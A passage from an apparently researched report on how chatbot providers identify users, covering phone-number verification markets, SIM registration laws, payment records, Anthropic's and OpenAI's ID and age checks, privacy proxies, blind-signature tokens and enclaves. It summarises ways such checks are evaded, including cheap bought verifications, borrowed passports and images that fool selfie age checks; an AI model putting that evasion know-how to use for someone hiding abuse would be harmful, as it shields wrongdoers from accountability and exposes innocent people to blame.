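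A provider's cap also applies only to its own service. Dek says that the same SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and that vendors recover the cost of the card from popular ones such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. A vendor might therefore sell a chatbot verification for much less than a third of the card's price, even if the chatbot provider allows only three accounts per number. The model in *Identity Amortization* covers one service at a time, so it leaves out this effect.

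In October 2025, the Latvian State Police dismantled a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and estimated that people had used it to create about 50 million online accounts. CyberScoop reported that officers seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. That is 1,250 accounts per seized card, but the true ratio is likely to be lower because the operators had probably discarded many other cards before the raid.

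### Where phone companies check identity

A phone number is better evidence of identity in a country where the phone company must see an identity document before it activates a SIM card. The chatbot provider still sees only a number, but the phone company can match it to a verified name. In the United States and the United Kingdom, anyone can buy a prepaid SIM card with cash and without showing a document, so the phone company may have no name to match to the number. A number is still easy to trace in those countries if the user pays for it through a monthly contract in their own name.

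China has one of the strictest systems. Its carriers must register customers under their real names, and since December 2019 they have also scanned the faces of people who take out new numbers. Since 2016, carriers have refused new numbers to customers who already have five with them. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires messaging and online publishing services to obtain users' real identity information and to turn away anyone who refuses to give it. Most websites comply by asking for a mainland mobile number. Users can still go by any nickname with each other.

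The Chinese government's first draft of its rules for generative AI, in April 2023, would have required providers to obtain real identity information from users. The final version, in force since August 2023, dropped that requirement but left the Cybersecurity Law in place. The final rules also require providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with their service, to keep records and to report to the authorities. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie generally have domestic users register with a mobile number.

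If Ruth lived in Shanghai and used her own phone, the police could identify her with two requests. The chatbot provider would give them the phone number behind the Frank account, and the carrier would give them her name, document number and photograph, none of which the provider would need to know. Since July 2025, a voluntary state scheme has also let people prove their identity to a website with a code issued through the police ministry. This means the website can learn even less about its users, though the state can still find out who they are.

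China's limit on phone numbers also makes it harder for one person to hold many accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic can count the accounts registered to a number, but they can't tell how many numbers a person has. A Chinese carrier can, at least among its own customers. Someone who used several carriers could still collect 15 or more numbers, so the limit hinders mass registration much more than it hinders someone who wants a second account.

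A phone company's registration record can be accurate and still lead to the wrong person if someone registers a SIM card for another person to use. Lrytas' *Nauja sukčių schema* (2026) reported that criminals in Lithuania have been recruiting young people through TikTok and Snapchat and paying them to register SIM cards in their own names. Darius Povilaitis, head of cybersecurity at the phone company Telia, said the criminals use these intermediaries to hide their identity and avoid responsibility. China evidently has the same problem, since its 2022 law against telecom fraud forbids people to illegally sell, rent out or lend their phone cards.

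The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But Russia and Indonesia also require people to register their SIM cards, and numbers from both countries were among the cheapest in the index, at 10 cents or less. So a registration rule alone doesn't make verifications expensive. Enforcement and SIM card prices probably matter at least as much.

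Laws aimed at vendors of phone verifications may be more effective. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, although those based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use to receive verification codes.

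A strict national rule does little to help a provider that accepts numbers from many countries. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see which country a number comes from, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. Before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Only the provider sees a chatbot user's number, so unless it requires one from the country where the user lives, a person in Tokyo can register with a British number that costs 10 cents.

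## Payment cards, identity documents and age checks

Banks must generally check a customer's identity before they issue a payment card, so a card can be traced to a named person more reliably than a phone number can. The chatbot provider never sees the results. When Ruth subscribes to ChatGPT with her own debit card, a payment processor takes the card number and gives OpenAI a token that lets OpenAI charge the card but is useless to anyone else. A merchant typically also receives the last four digits, the expiry date, the country of the bank, and the billing name and address that the customer typed.

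The billing name is weak evidence of a customer's identity. Before approving an online payment, banks often compare the postcode with their records, but many don't compare the name, so OpenAI could have a different name for a paying customer than her bank does. The bank can see that she paid OpenAI, but not what she asked ChatGPT to write.

Ruth can't break this link by taking her card off the account. According to OpenAI's *Removing a payment method*, past invoices remain after a customer removes a card, and OpenAI keeps billing records for accounting and support.

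### Prepaid cards, app stores and gift cards

A prepaid card can separate a payment from a name. In the United States, people can buy many of these cards in a shop with cash, and the issuer may never learn who uses them. EU law lets member states exempt some cards holding up to €150 from identity checks, but not for online payments above €50. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, at about $20 a month, is below the €50 limit, but the cheapest plan in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, at $100 a month, exceeds it. Merchants can usually recognise a prepaid card from its first few digits and may refuse it.

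ChatGPT subscribers can also pay through Apple or Google, which then keeps the card details in the customer's store account. OpenAI may still be able to link two ChatGPT accounts, because it may tell someone trying to subscribe that their Apple or Google Play account is already linked to a different ChatGPT account. If Ruth already pays for an account in her own name through Apple and tries to buy a subscription for Frank on the same phone, OpenAI could connect the two accounts without seeing her card.

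OpenAI also offers gift cards, which one person can buy and another can redeem. Any record of the purchase leads to the buyer, who may not know what the recipient types into the chatbot.

### Limits on paid accounts

Around the start of November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts people can use on one device. The rules, described in *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, apply to the Go, Plus and Pro plans, but not to free, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. A user over the limit sees "Device limit reached" at login, or loses access partway through a session, even if the payment for the new subscription has gone through. Signing out of one account does not make room for another.

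In *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), the German IT consultancy ctsd describes a similar limit on paid subscriptions per payment card and adds that OpenAI has not published the number allowed per card or per device. The consultancy attributes the device limit to fingerprinting but gives no source, so OpenAI may be using another method.

Both sources describe the limits as a way to stop people from running several $20 subscriptions to get more usage than one provides. ctsd considers the motive commercial and warns against mistaking it for an effort to fight abuse. The exemption for free accounts supports that reading, since a banned user can return with a free account as easily as with a paid one. OpenAI doesn't object to second accounts in themselves. In the same week, it began letting people stay signed in to two accounts on its mobile apps and switch between them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI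 Begins Rolling Out ChatGPT Account Switching on Mobile* (2026).

The limits don't affect Ruth while the Frank account is free. But to enforce them, OpenAI has to recognise a device or card across accounts, even after the user has signed out. It could use the same records to link the Frank account to one in Ruth's real name.

### How Claude's identity check works

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity" checks, and as part of other safety and compliance measures. It doesn't name the capabilities, and the other two categories are broad enough to cover almost any account.

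A user who receives the request needs an original government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents and digital IDs, including driving licences stored on a phone. The user photographs the document and may also have to take a live selfie, which ties the document to the person holding it. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. In what appears to be an earlier version of its instructions, which covered only individuals, Anthropic estimated that the process would usually take less than five minutes. If a photo is blurred, the user can try again, or contact Anthropic after running out of attempts.

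Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but it can view the records on Persona's, for example to review an appeal. It can therefore match a person's document to their chats. Anthropic promises not to train its models on verification data, and to disclose the data outside the companies involved only in response to valid legal process.

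Anthropic also says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. That is a little too strong, because the apparently earlier version also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Few users seem to face these checks. Anthropic says they apply to "a few use cases" but has given no number. A spokesperson linked the July policy change to flagged accounts.

Checking only flagged accounts spares most people from having to prove their identity, but the request often comes after the harmful message. If Anthropic asked Ruth for her passport after Claude had drafted her threats, she could refuse and keep the text. She might lose the account, but Anthropic wouldn't learn her name. If she complied, she would attach her name to everything already in the account.

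OpenAI can also close an account whose owner doesn't complete a required identity check. OpenAI's help centre lists this among the reasons for closing accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese report on a series of closures.

Anthropic can ban users even after they pass verification, for reasons that include being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location. The birth date on a passport could show whether a user is under 18, but the issuing country is much weaker evidence of where the account was created, since people travel and emigrate.

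### Proving an age without proving a name

To protect children, a service needs to know whether a user is old enough, and it can often find this out without learning the user's name. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) describes the methods that adult websites use or could use. The table compares several of these methods with age prediction, which ChatGPT uses.

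| Method | Evidence of age | Who may learn the person's name |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Account details and behaviour | Nobody |
| Selfie estimate | How old the face looks | Nobody, though the checking company receives an image of the face |
| Document and selfie | Birth date on the document | The checking company, and perhaps the service |
| Credit card | The assumption that the cardholder is an adult | The bank already knows it |
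| Email address | How long the address has existed | The email host may already know it |
| Ticket bought in a shop | Staff look at a document | The staff see it, but the website does not |

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. A model estimates whether the user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how they use it. If the user is estimated to be probably a minor, or the estimate is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. An adult restricted by mistake can remove the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona with a selfie or an identity document.

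Even an accurate age predictor will send many adults to Persona if the service is large enough. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and its model correctly flags 90% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 2% of the adults. It would restrict 9 million teenagers and 2 million adults, and miss 1 million teenagers. OpenAI could miss fewer teenagers by flagging people on weaker evidence, but it would then restrict more adults.

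Claude is for adults only, so Anthropic asks people to confirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over. In December 2025, it described a classifier that flags conversations in which users say they are minors, so that staff can review them and close accounts. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age. A teenager who lies at sign-up and never mentions school may still go undetected.

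Age prediction doesn't require a document from most users, but the provider has to study their behaviour. It does very little to make an adult traceable. Even if Ruth's behaviour made it clear that she was middle-aged, OpenAI would still know her only as Frank.

### Laws that push chatbots towards age checks

Some laws directly require age checks for certain chatbots or kinds of content. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for online pornography, and the regulator, Ofcom, says this includes services whose AI tools can generate it. In its 2025 guidance, Ofcom accepts methods including identity documents, age estimates from selfies, credit cards and email-based checks. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion chatbots to check users' ages before giving them sexually explicit material and some other harmful material.

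The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set out suitable ways to check age. These rules were written for services such as social networks, so they apply less clearly to chatbots than the British and Australian rules do.

California has mostly avoided asking for documents. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and requires extra protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors, but it doesn't require operators to verify anyone's age. Another law, AB 1043, due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies such as Apple and Google to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, then pass an age range to apps. An app would learn, for example, that someone is 13 to 15, but not their name or birth date. This system relies on the person who sets up the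 device to give the correct age.

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, proposed requiring companies to verify the age of every AI chatbot user by a method stronger than asking for a birth date, and to stop offering AI companions to minors.

### Stronger models for people who identify themselves

OpenAI also asks for identity documents for access to some of its models. It introduced organisation verification in April 2025, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Despite the name, the process checks an individual's government-issued ID. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Because few people have more than two or three identity documents, this check is harder to get around than one based on phone numbers, which someone can buy by the dozen.

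In February 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to computer security with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A model that can find flaws in software helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them, and both may type the same request. OpenAI therefore reduces some restrictions for users who verify their identity, and companies can request access for their security teams. Verification can't show that users have good intentions, but it gives them more to lose if they misuse the model, because OpenAI can exclude them and the police would know whom to question.

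Verified users can still lose their accounts. 凤凰网科技 reported that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber found his account closed without warning in November, although he belonged to one of OpenAI's security access programmes and protected the account with a physical security key. He suspected that the closure was caused by his connecting through VPN servers in different regions, but OpenAI did not publicly explain it.

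Anthropic appears to offer Claude subscribers a milder version of this trade. According to 新智元, subscribers with verified accounts on its $200-a-month Ultra plan no longer face a five-hour usage limit, though the weekly limit still applies. The article doesn't describe the verification.

These offers work only on people who want something that anonymous users can't get, and Ruth doesn't.

### How well the checks hold up

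In the most thorough study of the subject so far, from June 2026, Lavermicocca and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested the age checks on adult websites. They started with the 100 most visited adult sites in each of four countries, based on November 2025 traffic. Removing duplicates and sites such as dating services left 154. They visited each site through a connection in each country and recorded whether it checked their age.

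| Country | Sites with an age check, out of 154 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | 45% |
| France | 38 | 25% |
| Germany | 7 | 5% |
| Italy | 4 | 3% |

Most sites had no age check, even in the United Kingdom. Those that had one usually offered to estimate age from a selfie, including 60 of the 69 British sites and 36 of the 38 French ones. Only 14 of the British sites accepted identity documents, and no site in any country used a national digital identity scheme.

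The sites relied on 15 outside companies, ten of which estimated age from a selfie. The researchers tried to pass these ten companies' checks without an adult's live face, and counted a method as successful if it worked within three tries. Displaying images to the camera on another screen worked against five of the ten companies. Feeding false images directly to the software worked against nine companies on a simulated phone and seven on a real phone that the researchers had modified.

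All ten companies failed at least one test. Three accepted every kind of false image by every route, while one was fooled only on the modified phone. Free image effects fooled nine companies, but realistic video-game characters fooled only four.

The researchers also examined checks based on documents, cards and email addresses, and how websites connect to the companies that run the checks. They concluded that most methods, including a document combined with a selfie, were largely ineffective in practice.

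These results may not fully apply to chatbots. Persona, which works for both OpenAI and Anthropic, was not among the 15 companies. A selfie estimate is easier to fool than a document check that matches the user's face to the photo, because any adult face will pass. Someone trying to enter an adult website also needs to pass only once, while a chatbot provider can keep monitoring an account after the check and ask for another.

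Regulators might reply that they only want to stop children from stumbling on pornography, which a check can do without stopping a determined teenager. Lavermicocca and colleagues accept that this goal is legitimate, but argue that weak checks still burden everyone who has to show their face or a document. That burden is hard to justify if a child can easily get past the check.

When someone passes an age check with a borrowed face, the service admits one person who is too young, but a false pass on an identity check can lead the provider to hold the wrong person accountable. If Ruth passed an identity check with her sister's passport, the provider's records would name her sister as the person who wrote the threats. People can also buy accounts that someone else has verified, so the genuine document used to verify an account may belong to a person who has never used the chatbot.

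### Breaches, exclusion and chilled speech

The best argument for identity checks is that they make a ban harder to escape. A person can replace an email address in minutes and a phone number for a few cents, but not a passport. If the provider refuses to verify the same person twice, closing the account could keep them out for a long time. Checks may also deter people from misusing their accounts. Both benefits depend on how well the checks work and whether users can avoid them by choosing another service.

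Opponents worry most about stolen documents. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord announced that hackers had obtained government ID photos through a company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users might be affected, many of whom had sent in a document to appeal a decision about their age. It said its own systems had not been breached, and it cut off the contractor's access and refused to pay the hackers. The contractor, 5CA, denied that its systems were involved or that it had handled any government IDs for Discord.

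A few months earlier, hackers had taken about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had submitted for verification. Tea said the images were in an old storage system and that it had kept them to meet law enforcement requirements about cyberbullying.

Anthropic's safeguards address some of these risks. Persona encrypts the images, may use them only as its contract allows, and must delete them when the retention period ends. But the contract binds only Persona, and a thief who breaks in before the deletion date can take whatever images are still stored. Outsiders also struggle to check whether a verification company keeps its promises. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite investigations that found some services sending selfie videos to outside companies, and others embedding advertising trackers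 while promoting their privacy.

A breach could do more damage if it linked identity documents to chats. A criminal can use a stolen passport scan to impersonate its owner, and can also blackmail the owner if the scan is attached to a year of questions about an affair, an illness or a debt. With the documents at Persona and the chats at Anthropic, a thief would have to break into both companies, or into the account of an Anthropic employee with access to both sets of records.

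Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Anthropic's requirements also exclude people whose proof isn't accepted, such as a person with an expired passport, a refugee with a temporary paper document, or someone whose only driving licence is on their phone. Users also need a camera. Anthropic offers a form for people who can't pass, but it doesn't promise them another way to prove who they are.

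The effect on speech is harder to measure, because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask. In a 2026 joint statement, security and privacy scientists warned of exclusion, loss of privacy and "function creep", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. Someone might be willing to show a passport to prove they are an adult, but not if a court, an employer or a hostile government could later use the same record to find out who had asked about abortion or how to leave a violent husband.

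## Privacy services between user and provider

A privacy proxy is a service that passes prompts to a chatbot provider after removing the user's name, address and other metadata. Someone can use one to ask how to leave a violent husband without attaching their name to the question.

Suppose Ruth opens Duck.ai, a free chat page from the search company DuckDuckGo, and chooses an OpenAI model. Her browser connects to DuckDuckGo, which receives her IP address. DuckDuckGo's server puts her text into a new request, adds its own access key and sends the request to OpenAI from its own IP address. OpenAI handles the request under its contract with DuckDuckGo and returns the answer, which DuckDuckGo passes to Ruth. If she sends a second message, the first one goes to OpenAI again with it, because the model needs the earlier conversation for context.

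| Information | Ruth | Proxy | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Knows | Usually handles both | Knows |
| Ruth's IP address | Knows | Receives it with each request | Sees only the proxy's address |
| Ruth's name or card | Knows | Only if she subscribes | Does not know |
| Which conversations are hers | Knows | Could work it out from her address or a cookie | Can link messages within one conversation, but not easily beyond it |

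A VPN hides users from the provider less than DuckDuckGo's chat service does, because someone who signs in to ChatGPT through a VPN is still using their own account. But a VPN company normally can't read the prompts, because the browser has encrypted them, while DuckDuckGo has to handle the text to forward it. Users therefore have to trust DuckDuckGo to discard their IP addresses. If it does, an investigator who starts from OpenAI's records can trace a prompt only as far as DuckDuckGo.

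### Four services compared

According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company does not store Duck.ai chats by default, and recent conversations stay on the user's device. Its contracts require model providers to delete prompts and answers as soon as they have replied, and never to train on them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic may hold a chat in short-term memory for up to an hour to make later replies faster and cheaper. Anthropic may also keep chats when the law requires it or when necessary "to combat malicious use".

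DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, updated on 16 November 2026, lets providers keep the data longer. It requires them to delete it within 30 days, with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. Probably the help page describes current practice and the policy sets an outer limit.

For its statistics, DuckDuckGo sorts a random sample of messages into about 40 topics, such as coding or health. It discards the messages but keeps each topic, along with details such as the hour, the model and the approximate country. It also tells the model provider the user's time zone and, if the user opts in, their city.

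Leo is the assistant in the Brave browser. Brave says it collects no IP addresses or other identifiers that it could link to a Leo user. It stores no prompts or answers, apart from caching large prompts for a few minutes. Leo can also summarise the page a user is viewing or organise their open tabs, so a request may contain more personal information than the user typed.

Since June 2025, Brave has hosted all of Leo's models on its own infrastructure, according to Brave's *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?* This infrastructure includes rented servers. Brave's *Leo’s New Automatic Mode* explains that Claude runs on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, with data retention turned off. Anthropic generally doesn't receive prompts sent through Bedrock, so it can't check them for misuse.

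Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in December 2024, and people can use the feature without an OpenAI account. Under Apple's privacy terms, OpenAI then receives the request and any attachments but nothing tied to the user's Apple account. Apple hides the user's IP address but gives OpenAI a general location to help prevent fraud and comply with the law. OpenAI must not train on the request, or store it unless the law requires it. If the user signs in to ChatGPT through Siri, OpenAI's ordinary account policies apply instead.

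ProxyGPT, a research prototype, relays prompts through volunteers instead of a company (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, *ProxyGPT*, 2024). The user sends an encrypted prompt over Tor, a network that hides IP addresses, to a central server called the broker. The broker passes it to a volunteer, whose browser enters it into ChatGPT or Claude under the volunteer's own account and returns the answer. The broker can't read the messages, and the volunteer can read them but doesn't know who sent them. In a test with ChatGPT, the full answer took about 15 seconds on average, including about seven seconds for relaying.

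Because a dishonest volunteer could make up answers, the broker mixes in test prompts and sometimes requires cryptographic proof that the answer came from the chatbot. Volunteers who pass these checks earn credits for anonymous prompts of their own. They must use the credits on a different chatbot, since the provider they relayed to already knows their accounts and could look for the author among those accounts.

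| Service | What the service in the middle keeps | What the model provider has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | No chats by default; topic statistics; images flagged as child abuse material | Immediate deletion and no training, with the exceptions above |
| Brave Leo | No chats; large prompts for a few minutes; broad statistics | No retention of chats with Claude |
| ChatGPT through Siri, no account | Apple's general Siri policy allows transcripts under a random device code for six months, and without the code for up to two years | No training, and no storage unless the law requires it |
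| ProxyGPT | Encrypted messages for one day; the prompt may also stay in the volunteer's chat history | Nothing beyond its ordinary terms with the volunteer |

Pham and colleagues score anonymity by how evenly the provider's suspicion is spread across the people who may have written a prompt. If the provider suspects *n* people and gives person *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of having written it, the score is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ ÷ log₂ *n*. The score is 1 if everyone is equally likely and 0 if the provider is certain. One person can be badly exposed even when the score is fairly high. If OpenAI suspects 1,000 people, gives Ruth a 50% chance of being the author and divides the other 50% evenly among the rest, the score is about 0.6.

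### Paying without being recognised

A service that charges for access has to check that each user has paid, and a card payment can usually identify them. Brave addresses this by giving Leo's paying subscribers tokens that prove they have a subscription without showing which one. Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025) traces the idea to papers by the cryptographer David Chaum in the 1980s. Chaum invented the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never reads.

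The simplest version uses RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. The issuer publishes a number *n*, the product of two primes, and an exponent *e*, and keeps a second exponent, *d*, secret. For example, *n* could be 3 × 11 = 33, with *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. Each result is the remainder after division by 33. Raising a whole number below 33 to the power of 3 and then 7 gives back the original number, because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.

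1. Ruth's browser chooses a secret serial number, *m* = 5, and a random blinding number, *r* = 2.
2. It multiplies *m* by *r*ᵉ. This gives 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends the 7 to the issuer with Ruth's payment.
3. The issuer signs the 7 by raising it to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, which the issuer sends back.
4. Ruth's browser removes the blinding by dividing by 2. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. 28 × 17 = 476 leaves a remainder of 14.
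5. Later, Ruth presents the token, which is the pair 5 and 14. Anyone can check it with the public numbers, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

The issuer computes (*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*. The user then divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on the serial number *m*, which the issuer never saw.

The issuer's sales record shows that Ruth sent 7 and received 28. This fits both her token and the token made of 2 and 29, which she would have got with a blinding number of 26. For every possible token, exactly one blinding number fits the record. Since her browser chose the number at random and kept it secret, nobody can work out from these figures which token was hers, however much computing power they have.

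Real issuers use values of *n* with more than 600 digits, because anyone who can factor *n* can work out *d* and forge tokens. They also scramble the serial number before signing it, since without this step anyone could multiply two valid tokens to make a third. To stop Ruth from spending a token twice, whoever accepts it keeps a list of used serial numbers.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of token for general use on the web. Checking the first kind requires the issuer's secret key, while anyone can check the second with a public key. With the second kind, one company can sell tokens and another can accept them.

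The cryptography hides a user only among the people who bought tokens signed with the same key. If a user buys the only token sold that day and spends it a minute later, the timing reveals who they are. A dishonest issuer could also identify users by signing each buyer's tokens with a different key, so users need a way to check that everyone gets the same one.

### Unlinkable inference

In February 2026, Ken Liu and Erik Chi, doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, published a design that uses blind signatures for what they call unlinkable inference, where "inference" means running a model to get an answer. In an interview for Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu said that the company running the model should not be able to link a person's queries to each other or to the person. The service in the middle should not know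 who the user is or see the prompts, or it would become a new place where people's data collects.

*Open Anonymity Station* describes the Open Anonymity Project's chat app, in which the user first obtains blind-signed tickets. The app presents these to a server called a station, which checks them without learning who obtained them and issues a temporary access key. The app then uses that key to send prompts without passing them through the station. In the published version, the key comes from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many providers' models, so OpenRouter handles the prompts on their way to the provider.

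The Open Anonymity Project claims that an observer of its *oa-chat* app couldn't tell whether 100 requests came from 100 people or from one. That is a little too strong, because the app changes its key only with each new session, so messages within a session can still be linked. Blind signatures also don't hide IP addresses, so a user who wants to hide theirs needs a VPN or a relay.

### Hiding the question instead of the person

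All these designs let whoever runs the model read the prompt. Cryptography can hide it even from them, but the model then runs very slowly. Pham and colleagues cite one of the best methods, which took eight minutes to generate a single token, roughly a word or part of one, with a fairly small model.

A faster method uses hardware called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look inside. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip that runs AI models. The user's device and the enclave first agree on a temporary encryption key. The enclave then proves that it is a genuine H100 in its confidential mode, a step called attestation. The device sends the encrypted prompt only after this step, and only the enclave can decrypt it. Attestation can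 also cover the software, so the device can refuse a server running a version that keeps logs.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to process. Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it, and a phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running a published version. The system also hides who is making the request by using single-use credentials based on blind RSA signatures and a relay run by another company.

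Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models in a similar sealed environment. It was first used for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings. In May 2026, Meta introduced Incognito Chat, which it called a "completely private" way to talk to Meta AI on WhatsApp. Meta had described a similar system for WhatsApp in 2025. In that design, a relay hides users' IP addresses, and credentials show only that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app.

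Some privacy proxies now offer enclaves too. Two of Duck.ai's free models run in enclaves at a company called Tinfoil, which can't read the prompts. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes a similar option for Leo. Brave introduced this option in a test version of its browser with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. But an ordinary employee who opened the chat logs, or a hacker who stole them, would find no readable conversations.

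An enclave also prevents much of a provider's usual abuse monitoring. The model can still refuse a request, and the company can run an automatic filter inside the enclave. But the company's staff can't read a suspicious conversation unless the software sends it out, and users could discover any such exception by inspecting the software. Duck.ai openly makes an exception for uploaded images and files, which it sends to an outside company, even for the Tinfoil models, to check for child sexual abuse material.

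If Ruth used an enclave through an ordinary account, the provider might know that she had chatted at nine o'clock, but not that she had asked for help with threats. If she used an OpenAI model through Duck.ai instead, OpenAI could read the request but not see that she had sent it.

### Who can act on abuse

OpenAI can refuse a prompt sent through Duck.ai's proxy, and it can cut off the whole proxy as it can any other developer, but it can't ban a single Duck.ai user. The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends would allow such a ban only if the proxy gave each user a lasting code, which would let OpenAI link all of that user's chats.

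If a provider cuts off a proxy, everyone who uses the proxy loses access to the provider's models. According to figures collected by Pham and colleagues, DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai had an estimated 400,000 monthly visitors in early 2025, compared with almost 600 million for ChatGPT. OpenAI would lose little business by ending its contract with DuckDuckGo, so DuckDuckGo has a strong reason to control abuse itself.

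| Design | Who can read the prompt | Who could shut out one person |
|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai, standard models | DuckDuckGo and the model provider | DuckDuckGo, if it can recognise the person |
| Brave Leo | Brave, and Amazon for Claude | Probably nobody |
| ChatGPT through Siri, no account | OpenAI, and possibly Apple | Apple |
| ProxyGPT | The volunteer and the provider | Nobody, though the provider can ban the volunteer |
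| Open Anonymity | OpenRouter and the model provider | Nobody for longer than a session |
| Enclave with an ordinary account | Nobody | The company, but without seeing what the person asked |

DuckDuckGo's terms forbid harassing or threatening content, fraud, malware and sexually explicit material. The company says its safety features may block some prompts and answers, and that it may suspend people who break the rules. The terms do not explain how it would recognise a suspended user who has no account and whose address it has discarded. They also make users liable for DuckDuckGo's losses if their misuse gets the company sued, although it would first have to identify them. Its firmest commitment is to keep images flagged as child sexual abuse material and report them to the authorities.

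The Leo section of Brave's privacy notice describes how the company collects query statistics but mentions no monitoring for abuse. Brave could cancel a subscription, but it couldn't tell which subscriber had sent a harmful prompt. When it launched Leo on desktop in 2023, Brave said it couldn't link requests to IP addresses either, so it probably can't single out a free user.

ProxyGPT volunteers can use a small model to screen prompts before relaying them. In a test on 1,928 prompts, the model caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and 79% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. By those figures, it missed about 340 of the 1,039 unsafe prompts and flagged about 185 of the 889 harmless ones.

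A volunteer could lose an account over something a stranger wrote. If Ruth sent her request through ProxyGPT and OpenAI reported it, the police would start with the volunteer, who couldn't identify Ruth. Three of the five people who tried the system as both users and volunteers worried that strangers' prompts could clutter their account history or get them into legal trouble. The filter only partly reassured them. Pham and colleagues reply that providers should be mainly responsible for preventing harmful answers, by training their models to refuse.

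That defence works best against a request that is plainly harmful by itself. It is weaker against someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate sessions. The provider could notice the pattern in an ordinary account, but it cannot tell that unlinkable sessions come from the same person. Other designs try to make anonymous users accountable without naming them. *ZK API Usage Credits*, for example, would confiscate a deposit from users who exceed their allowance.

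### What ordinary users gain

Most people who want privacy from a chatbot provider intend no harm. Liu gives the example of asking how to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people might ask that, and the question becomes sensitive only when someone attaches a name to it. A proxy protects these users even if the provider is later breached, starts selling advertising based on chats or receives a court order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations.

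Pham and colleagues argue that anonymity also lets people speak without fear of surveillance or retaliation, which matters most to marginalised groups. The people who tested ProxyGPT worried that providers would store their personal details indefinitely or train models on them, and they doubted that deleting a chat would remove everything. All five recommended the system for sensitive questions, although they found it slow.

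A proxy is a small burden on honest users compared with an identity check, because they don't have to show a passport, and Duck.ai and Leo are free. It may also add little to what a determined wrongdoer can already do with a free account under a false name, though it removes the record that links one session to the next.

A proxy gives much less protection when the prompt describes its author. Liu gives the example of someone who uploads a CV and then starts a therapy session. Pham, Sheils and colleagues found in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (2026) that even without such an obvious clue, a provider can sometimes match a proxied prompt to a known user's earlier chats.

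## Shared, resold and mirror-site access

DuckDuckGo sends its users' prompts to OpenAI and Anthropic with both companies' permission. Many other people use chatbots through someone else's account without the provider's permission. Some share a family login, and others are customers of resellers that run thousands of accounts. In each case the provider has one account holder on record for messages from several people, and that holder may not have written any of them.

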